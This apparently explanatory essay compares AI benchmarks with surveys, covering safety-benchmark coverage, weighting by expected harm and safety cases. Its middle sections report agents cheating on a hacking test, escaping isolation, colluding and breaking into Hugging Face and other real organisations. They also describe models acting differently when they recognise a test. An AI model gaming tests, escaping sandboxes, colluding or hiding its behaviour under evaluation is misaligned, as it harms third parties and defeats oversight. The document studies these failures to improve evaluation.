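Prandi and colleagues compared benchmark questions with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The four main ones are harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The code also lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that could create these risks.

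The researchers started with the benchmarks that five leading developers reported and excluded those for programming and mathematics. They kept BBQ, TruthfulQA and three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest of which is MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard academic questions. They used a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to label all 194,955 questions by which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each one tested. On the 597 questions that human experts had also labelled, the model's labels agreed well with theirs (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities).

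The model assigned 104,640 questions to the tendency to state falsehoods, 56,249 to discriminatory bias and 36,258 to unreliable performance. Five of the 22 categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replicating or self-improving, automating AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and coordinating badly or conflicting with them.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the four risks. The last column below is a stricter count that includes only the categories closest to each risk.

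| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 |

Manipulation looks well covered only because the researchers counted false and biased answers as part of it, and these make up 94% of its total. Just 642 questions concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. For loss of control, the stricter count leaves out 813 questions on misalignment with human intent because, as Prandi and colleagues point out, most of them test knowledge of ethical theories. On the stricter count, less than 0.4% of the questions deal directly with any of the four risks. The code doesn't specify which categories belong to which risk, so the researchers had to group them themselves, and the shares in the table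 depend heavily on that grouping.

### Doubtful labels and missing tests

Some of the model's labels are implausible. It classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of whether a model states falsehoods. It probably gave both labels to a large block of questions regardless of their content. An exam question can show whether a model knows the answer, but not whether it would use that knowledge to hurt someone. These labels account for more than half of the audit's count for CBRN weapons.

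MMLU has a similar effect on the count for false statements, because the model classified most of its factual questions as tests of the tendency to make them. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making something up. The audit also seems to count too many MMLU questions. It includes 115,700, while the test has about 16,000. The audit's figure probably includes some 100,000 practice questions from other datasets that come with a common download of MMLU.

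The check against human labels gives little evidence about the rarest categories. A sample of 597 questions would most likely contain none of the 31 on offensive hacking, so the good overall agreement doesn't show that the model can recognise such questions. The zeros are still believable, because BBQ and MMLU weren't designed to test whether a model evades oversight.

The audit's choice of benchmarks matters more. It leaves out SecureBio, a test of dangerous biological knowledge that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, according to the researchers' survey. It also has no dedicated hacking tests, although Anthropic had been using one, Cybench, since February 2025, six months before the audit appeared. Prandi and colleagues say that they wanted to examine the benchmarks developers disclose most often, and that they know companies commission more specialised tests. The audit is therefore good evidence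 that developers can't demonstrate safety with these six benchmarks, but weak evidence about their testing as a whole.

### Identifying risks before choosing tests

Companies that sign the code start by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, rather than starting with popular benchmarks and looking for risks they might cover. They must consider past incidents and near misses, among other information, and analyse where each risk could come from. They then decide which of these risks are systemic for their model and add those the code specifies for every model.

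For each of these risks, the company first writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then chooses tests that suit the risk, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must reduce it and repeat the process before going ahead.

A company that follows these steps can't leave out CBRN weapons just because the available benchmarks contain few questions about them. But it may still overlook a risk when it compiles the list. The European Commission's code partly guards against this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which works much like an open question in a survey. The code's list of sources of risk is also explicitly incomplete. The final version has 14 capabilities and 10 propensities, slightly more than the audit used, along with circumstances such as weak infrastructure security and the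 level of human oversight. Questions put to a model can't measure those last two, because they aren't properties of the model.

### Weighting questions by expected harm

Even accurate labels would only show how many questions there are about each risk. A better comparison is with *expected harm*, the number of cases expected in a year multiplied by the harm each one does. In this invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 questions:

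| Class of harm | Questions | Expected cases per year | Cost per case | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or biased answers | 900 | 10,000 | $500 | $5 million |
| Fraud with the model's help | 100 | 50 | $500,000 | $25 million |
| Attack on a power grid | 0 | 0.01 | $7 billion | $70 million |

False and biased answers are the subject of 90% of the benchmark's questions but account for 5% of the expected harm. Together with fraud, they give the benchmark a coverage share of 30%.

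The cost of an attack on the grid is the least certain number in the table, because there are few comparable events to learn from. If everything else stays the same, the coverage share depends on it as follows:

| Cost of a grid attack | Total expected harm | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|
| $700 million | $37 million | 81% |
| $3 billion | $60 million | 50% |
| $7 billion | $100 million | 30% |
| $70 billion | $730 million | 4% |

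Two experts could agree about every question in the benchmark and still disagree about whether it covers most of the harm or almost none. The frequency is uncertain too. If the cost and the frequency could each be ten times higher or lower, the coverage share could range from 0.4% to 98%.

The omission can also reverse the apparent trend. Suppose a new version of the model gives half as many false answers but doubles the chance of a grid attack. Its benchmark score improves, but expected harm rises from $100 million to $167.5 million.

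People can dispute weighting risks by expected harm, just as they can dispute weighting work by pay. Many people would rather accept a certain loss of $70 million than a 1% chance of losing $7 billion, though the expected loss is the same, and some harms can't sensibly be given a dollar value. The code lets companies rate a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", instead of numbers. Nobody can calculate a coverage share from such ratings, but it's still easy to check whether a risk rated critical has any tests.

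### Why incident records are a poor substitute

Scientists could check the official methane inventory by measuring the air above gas fields, but no comparable measurement exists for harm that hasn't happened yet. Experts can forecast the total harm, though usually by thinking through the hazards they know about, so their forecast may leave out the same hazards as the benchmark.

Records of past incidents provide some outside evidence, but they over-represent frequent harms. In the invented example, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a grid attack. If none occurs, anyone judging by the records would attribute 83% of the harm to fraud and 17% to false answers, and would have no reason to add a question about the grid.

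Someone also has to notice an incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had access to the internet. Anthropic found six runs in which models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and the earliest of the three incidents dated back to April, about three months before the review.

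If Anthropic had checked a random sample of 1,000 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been 4%. With 10,000 runs, it would have been about 36%. A Good-Turing estimate doesn't help here because it requires a random sample, and a targeted search found these events.

Public databases are also selective, because someone has to decide what to file and how to count it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor dated 1 September, covers all three break-ins, so counting entries would give one incident even though there were three victims.

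### When agents under test reached real organisations

OpenAI's incident happened in July 2026, during tests of how well its models could hack. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software inside a sealed environment. According to OpenAI's August technical report, some agents trying to cheat on the test got out onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

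Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents that should each have been working alone found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others, and together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

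The investigators' counts are approximate because they had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They studied only the period up to 13 July and did not verify OpenAI's own report.

ExploitGym did measure a relevant capability. OpenAI could have learned from a high score that a model was good at breaking into software. But the benchmark tests agents separately, so it doesn't measure what hundreds of them can do together. It also doesn't measure whether an agent that can attack its assigned target will attack others too.

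Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These tasks do not affect a ranking of models, because every model fails them, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. As with heating in the block of flats, a major contributor to the quantity that mattered had no effect on the differences between scores.

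OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. Testing each condition separately does not easily cover such a combination. Suppose a harm occurs only if three conditions coincide, and each is present in 1% of runs. If the conditions are independent, the harm will occur in one run in a million. But if the first condition raises the chance of each of the other two to 50%, it will occur in one run in 400. With ten possible conditions, there are 120 combinations of three to examine.

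If a harm has three necessary conditions, removing any one of them prevents all of it. Researchers could therefore attribute 100% of the harm to each condition, so they can't rank the conditions by their shares. They can add up the expected harm from fraud and from attacks on power grids, but they can't divide one attack between its causes as they would divide a household's energy use between lamps and heating.

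The test setting was the main contributor to Anthropic's three incidents. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, another correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself otherwise, and a third stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' goals, though it also says that the lengths one model went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

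A benchmark of the models alone could not have revealed the misconfiguration. A correct estimate of the danger to customers would also have left out these incidents, because the agents caused harm before release and without the usual safeguards. After its own incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests a lower risk to customers, but it would not have helped Hugging Face.

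The EU's code already names several of these contributors. It lists collusion between AI systems as a propensity and includes weak infrastructure security among its other sources of risk. Collusion was one of the categories for which the six audited benchmarks had no questions, so this part of the problem was a lack of indicators rather than a gap in the code's list. However, the word "collusion" alone would hardly have led anyone to test a thousand agents with impossible tasks and a way to communicate.

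The timing of assessments may also leave a gap. Companies that follow the code carry out lighter checks throughout development, but they need to complete the full process only before putting a model on the market and after certain later changes. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### Benchmarks as a minimum check

A developer could reply that safety benchmarks are a minimum check, not an estimate of total harm. Failing a brake test is a good reason to keep a car off the road, but passing one doesn't predict how many accidents the driver will have. Similarly, a model that readily explains how to commit fraud shouldn't be released, whatever other dangers the benchmark leaves out. For this purpose, each question has to identify a real fault, but the questions don't have to cover most of the expected harm.

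The defence is sound as long as developers and regulators treat a pass in the same limited way. Prandi and colleagues worry that a company could cite a large number of questions on bias and falsehoods as proof of extensive safety testing. They recommend that regulators also ask for evidence such as attacks by expert testers and monitoring of models in use. Developers already do some of this. Expert testers can change their approach when they see something odd, which isn't possible with a fixed set of questions.

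Monitoring can detect harm that nobody thought to test for, but someone has to understand what it detects. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff followed an alert to agents communicating through a shared internal service, and decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of the service. They shut it down and added restrictions, but the hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI detected the activity connected with Hugging Face on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

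Better investigations could turn such events into new tests. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A record with those details would show what contributed to an AI system gaining unauthorised access, not only that it did so.

### Safety cases and the list of hazards

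A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author typically starts with the main claim, divides it into a claim about each hazard, and supports each with test results or other evidence. The EU's code similarly requires a company, before release, to justify in detail why its model's systemic risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

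This is clearly better than a table of scores. The author has to explain why each test is relevant to its hazard, so nobody can use 50,000 questions about bias to support a claim about hacking. A reviewer can also see immediately if no evidence addresses a hazard on the list.

A safety case that addresses hazards one by one can establish overall safety only if it lists every important hazard. If it shows that each of five hazards has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total chance from those five is at most 0.5%. An unlisted sixth hazard with a 2% chance could raise the total to as much as 2.5%. Making each of the five known hazards ten times less likely to cause a disaster would lower that upper limit only to 2.05%.

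To this extent, a safety case moves the coverage problem from the questions to the list of hazards. That still helps, because a reviewer can challenge a written list and compare it with lists from other sources. The code also tells companies to leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been. A company could use this margin to allow for hazards it has missed, but would have little evidence on how large to make it.

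Some safety cases can rely on a barrier instead of listing every hazard. If a model really can't reach the internet, it can't attack anyone over it, whatever its reasons and however many copies are running. One well-supported claim then covers many hazards, including some that nobody has thought of.

However, both companies were relying on such a claim in 2026. OpenAI had designed its test environment to isolate the agents, and Anthropic believed that its models were offline. A safety case that relies on a barrier has to list the ways the barrier could fail instead of the harms it should prevent. That list may well be shorter and easier to test, for instance by checking every connection before a run starts. Anthropic now says such a check could have prevented its incidents. The list can also be incomplete, which is why OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers. A second barrier helps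 if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first, so the safety case would also need evidence that the two have no common weakness.

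## Adding missing items to surveys and to benchmarks

Once researchers know what a measure leaves out, they have to write an indicator for it, administer it, score the results and join them to the existing series. The council could write a question about heating in an afternoon and score it by adding each answer to the household's total. It would have more trouble getting people to fill in a longer form and comparing the new totals with last year's. Benchmark evaluators can usually run extra tasks and compare the results with older ones fairly easily, but some of the most important missing tasks are very hard to write or score.

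### Long questionnaires and tireless models

Many people abandon a long questionnaire or answer its last questions carelessly. Survey researchers call the time and effort they ask of people *respondent burden*. They can reduce it by giving each person only some of the questions. Suppose a survey has 60 questions and each of 2,000 people gets a random 30. About 1,000 people answer any given question, which is plenty for an average, but only about 490 answer both questions in any given pair. Nobody answers all 60, so the researcher can't add up anyone's total without guessing the missing answers.

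Models don't tire, and evaluators normally start every task in a fresh session, so one task can't affect the next. The same model can therefore do all the tasks, which lets researchers check directly how well scores on the old tasks predict scores on the new ones. For example, the JobBench comparison of computer work with management was possible only because the same 14 models had done both.

Running a longer benchmark takes more computation and staff time. METR regularly measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs could finish in a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR has limited capacity and skips some models.

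The computation can be expensive too. By September 2026, attempts on Epoch AI's FrontierMath set of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős had used over $220,000 of computation in total. Even at $10 per attempt, giving 20 models six attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $120,000.

### Running old models on new tasks

The Office for National Statistics could revise its crime figures back to 1981 only where it had kept people's answers. It couldn't go back and ask people in 1995 about fraud. But an evaluator can run a model from 2023 on a task written today, as long as they still have access to the model.

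METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), did this on purpose. It included a new set of short software tasks that could measure models from before 2023. The study's main result for each model is a *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the model has an even chance of success. Length here means how long a skilled person takes. The researchers fit a curve that can be written as

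chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with task length in place of difficulty. If β is 0.69, a model with a time horizon of 16 hours succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks.

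METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an extension of the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then ran 14 of its 33 earlier models again. These are some of the estimates, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |

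GPT-5's time horizon is 26 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 61 times on the new one. METR ran both models on the new suite. If it had instead compared GPT-5's new figure with GPT-4's old one, the ratio would have been 40, which is wrong for both suites.

METR did not settle which ratio is right. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them, and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. For models since 2023, the estimated time for horizons to double fell from 165 days to 131. Rerunning old models removes the break in a series, but the series may still measure something different from before.

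Evaluators also cannot rerun every model. METR left out 19, some because their developers had withdrawn them and others because they had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. To calculate the trend since 2019, METR combined its old estimates for those three with new estimates for later models, and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. The doubling times match partly because both trends use the same estimates for the three oldest models.

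A model that is still available may also perform differently if the software around it has changed. METR had moved to a new evaluation system, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. With the new system, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The ratio between their time horizons therefore doubled, from 13 to 27. Much of this change may be due to chance. METR found significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better with the old system, and three models tested on the new suite got nearly the same results with either system. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they replace interviews with online forms, but they usually need two groups of people to measure the effect.

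### Fresh variants and leaked answers

If a benchmark's tasks and answers are public, developers may include them in training data, deliberately or not. This can spoil comparisons with older models, because a model from 2027 can have trained on tasks published in 2026, but a model from 2024 can't. Suppose both models can solve half of 100 new tasks without having seen the answers, and the newer one has memorised the answers to a random 30. The newer model will score about 65% and the older one about 50%, even though they are equally good at solving the tasks.

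Evaluators can keep tasks private, although they still have to send them to whoever runs the model. For openly available models, METR looks for a provider that doesn't retain the data. Evaluators can also create variants of a task by changing its numbers, names or files. If a model scores 65% on the original tasks and 50% on variants of equal difficulty, the gap is good evidence of memorisation. Survey researchers also randomise their wording, but few people would be willing to answer ten versions of the same question.

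Fresh variants don't add a missing contributor, and a template with a mistake in it will produce a mistake in every variant.

Inventing a useful new kind of test is harder, and AI systems are not yet much help with it. One task in METR's November 2026 results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), required models to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

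### Tasks that take a person days

Making tasks longer is harder than adding more of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but only five of 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours because this model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few that could show the limit of its ability, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

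Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. A model with a 50% chance of passing each task has a 38% chance of passing at most one or at least four. With 50 tasks, its score would almost never be as low as 20% or as high as 80%. Running each of the five tasks six times helps less than it might seem, because a model often passes every run of a task or fails every run. METR found that, among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

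Each long task also needs a figure for how long it takes a person. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Suppose it wants three successful attempts, half of all attempts fail, and failures take as long as successes. A 30-minute task then needs three hours of paid work, while a 40-hour task needs 240 hours, or six working weeks. Respondent burden is therefore still a problem, but it falls on the people being timed. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

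Averaging the times of only the successful attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who gave up might have needed much longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes 40% longer than recorded, every horizon should be 40% longer too, but the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out because METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people.

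There is also an error in the other direction. METR thinks its recorded times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because people hired for a test don't know the project.

By November, METR had reduced the spring's shortage of long tasks by adding some that it expects to take people far longer. Faisal reports that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the wider coverage relies more on judgement about how long each task takes.

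A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* suggests that AI systems could learn to estimate how long a task would take a person, so that nobody would have to attempt it. Researchers would have to calibrate the system on tasks that people have completed, and most of those are short. It might predict times for new two-hour tasks very well and still be wrong about a 200-hour task. The comment also mentions measures that do not use human hours. These might show how much AI speeds up research, but they could not be joined to the old series.

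### Tasks without an answer key

METR's original tasks can all be scored automatically, which makes them cheap to run thousands of times but limits what they can cover. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the original study's list of ways the tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring restricts the form of a solution and leaves less room for value judgements. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others, and few of them punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

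Such work is easier to cover in a survey than in a benchmark. To find out whether a manager motivated their team, someone can ask the team. The answers may be biased, but the team and its year of work already exist. An evaluator who wants to test a model on the same skill has to set up the situation and then find people to judge the result. METR's newest suite contains only a few tasks that depend heavily on judgement. Faisal quotes METR researcher Matt Putz as saying that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

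Evaluators can record what happens in real work instead of writing test tasks, much as nutrition researchers use diet records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the research tasks that the company's staff give them. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

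These records include work that no benchmark author would have thought to include, but the mix of tasks can change from month to month. Suppose staff use agents only for those two kinds of work, and monitoring grows from 20% of the tasks to 40%. The overall success rate would then rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved. Outsiders can't check for this by running an older model on the same tasks, because the tasks are internal to OpenAI.

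Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such records to argue that automatic scoring favours tidy tasks and so exaggerates what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the second figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections based on METR's earlier results are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, because a specialist who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers take. If that accounted for a full factor of ten, the projections would still be about three to four times as long, which is a large gap for anyone trying to predict when AI could do a researcher's job.

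Hard benchmark questions often contain errors, even when they have a single right answer. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems. METR removed or revised 68 of its original 170 tasks, or 40%, though for 13 of them it changed only its figure for how long the task takes a human. The others were generally confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. If 5 of 50 problems have the wrong answer on file, a model that solves all 50 scores only 90%, because its correct answers to those five are marked wrong. Few people can check the most difficult problems, so such errors may go unnoticed for a long time. Once someone finds them, evaluators can rescore stored answers or run the models again. But a survey researcher who discovers that a question was ambiguous can't find out how last year's respondents would have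 answered a clear one.

### Harms that nobody can stage

A crime survey records harm by asking people what has happened to them. AI safety evaluators want to know about harm before it happens, and they can't let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it would succeed. They can test the skills it would need or build a simulated grid, but a simulation contains only the defences and weak points that its designers thought of. Nobody has a total for future harm to check the result against.

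The model may also recognise the simulation. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better with transcripts of agents at work than with ordinary chats. That year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so the rate of suspicion may be higher.

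Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, a the rate of harmful behaviour in those tests and b the rate in the others. The evaluator records

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 4% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it suspects one. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 2%. If its successor recognises 90% of them and is otherwise the same, the measured rate is five times lower, at 0.4%, even though the successor is no safer in use. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

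Models also mistake real situations for tests. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models mostly treated real companies' systems as part of an exercise. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use, but a model that has learned to expect realistic tests may have more reason to doubt that a real situation is real.

Survey respondents know they are being surveyed, and some hide things, but they usually report behaviour from another time and place. Someone who exaggerates their recycling to an interviewer hasn't changed how much they recycled last month. A benchmark records behaviour during the test, so a model that reacts to being tested changes the behaviour being measured. Monitoring models in use avoids this problem, but it can only be done after release.

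### Training towards the score

AI developers use benchmark results to decide what to work on, so a missing item can affect the models as well as their scores. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, according to Newsroom America. Tasks that a computer can check are therefore easier both to test and to train on, and models may improve least at the work that benchmarks leave out.

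The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained a similar problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employer rewards only the work it can measure, employees may move their effort away from the rest. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time on curiosity or clear speech. Take an employee who spends x hours a day on measured work and y hours on unmeasured work that they enjoy to some extent, and suppose they maximise

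αx + 12 ln y − ½(x + y)²

Here α is the bonus for each measured hour, the second term is the satisfaction from unmeasured work, and the last term is the strain of working longer. As long as the employee does both kinds of work, the best choice is y = 12/α unmeasured hours and x = α − 12/α measured hours. With a bonus of 4, the employee does one measured hour and three unmeasured ones. With a bonus of 6, the employee does four measured hours and two unmeasured ones, working longer overall but doing a third less unmeasured work. Holmström and Milgrom use this kind of reasoning to explain why employers may prefer a fixed wage even when they can measure some of the work well.

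The result depends on the two kinds of work competing for effort. If measured work made unmeasured work easier, the bonus could increase both. AI developers have limited staff and computing budgets, so some competition is likely, but training a model in programming may also improve its reasoning about management. The harm from leaving a skill out of a benchmark depends on how much of the improvement in measured skills carries over to it.

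Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a more extreme case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), where an AI system's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. They assumed that the person always prefers more of each attribute, that all the attributes draw on limited shared resources, and that the system keeps optimising the same objective. If the process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value.

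Suppose a system has $100 to spend on speed and safety, and their value to its owner is √speed + √safety. The system starts with $20 on speed, $50 on safety and $30 unspent, which gives a value of 11.5. Its objective includes only speed. It first spends the unused $30 on speed, which raises the value to 14.1, so an owner who watched only the early results would have no reason for concern. Then it moves the safety money to speed as well, and the value falls to 10.

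In this example the loss has a limit, because spending on safety can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the total value can fall without limit, and show that a person can do better by updating the objective over time. Adding missing items is one way to do this. Their result shows where relentless optimisation of an incomplete score would lead, but their assumptions don't exactly fit how developers currently use benchmarks. Developers look at many scores, customers complain about faults that no benchmark covers, and improving one ability doesn't always use up resources that another needs.

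Survey results can become targets too. Because the British government's measure of violence against women and girls counts victims rather than attacks, an agency under pressure to meet the target might give priority to people who are easier to help. But few households will change how they live to improve a survey result, and a government can't repeat a year with different policies, as an AI developer can test different versions of a model.

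A developer can test twenty versions of a model and publish only the highest score. If the versions are equally good and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of two points, the published score will be on average 3.7 points above that version's true level. Surveys and benchmarks therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large because developers can respond to a score so quickly and often.

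### Which omissions are easier to repair

| What is missing | Compared with a survey, adding it to a benchmark is | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many short tasks with checkable answers | Easier | Models don't tire, and one model can take them all |
| Results for earlier years | Easier | Evaluators can run older models that are still available |
| A check on wording or memorised answers | Easier | Evaluators can generate random variants |
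| A contributor that nobody has thought of | Equally hard | Nobody can write an item for it |
| An agreed weight for unlike contributors | Equally hard | Pay, hours and harm support different weights |
| Work that takes days or weeks | Harder | People still have to provide or estimate the human times |
| Work that depends on judgement | Harder | Evaluators have to set up the situation and find qualified judges |
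| Severe harm | Harder | Evaluators can't stage it, and a model may recognise a simulation |
| Abilities that developers neglect because no benchmark scores them | Harder | The omission affects training as well as measurement |
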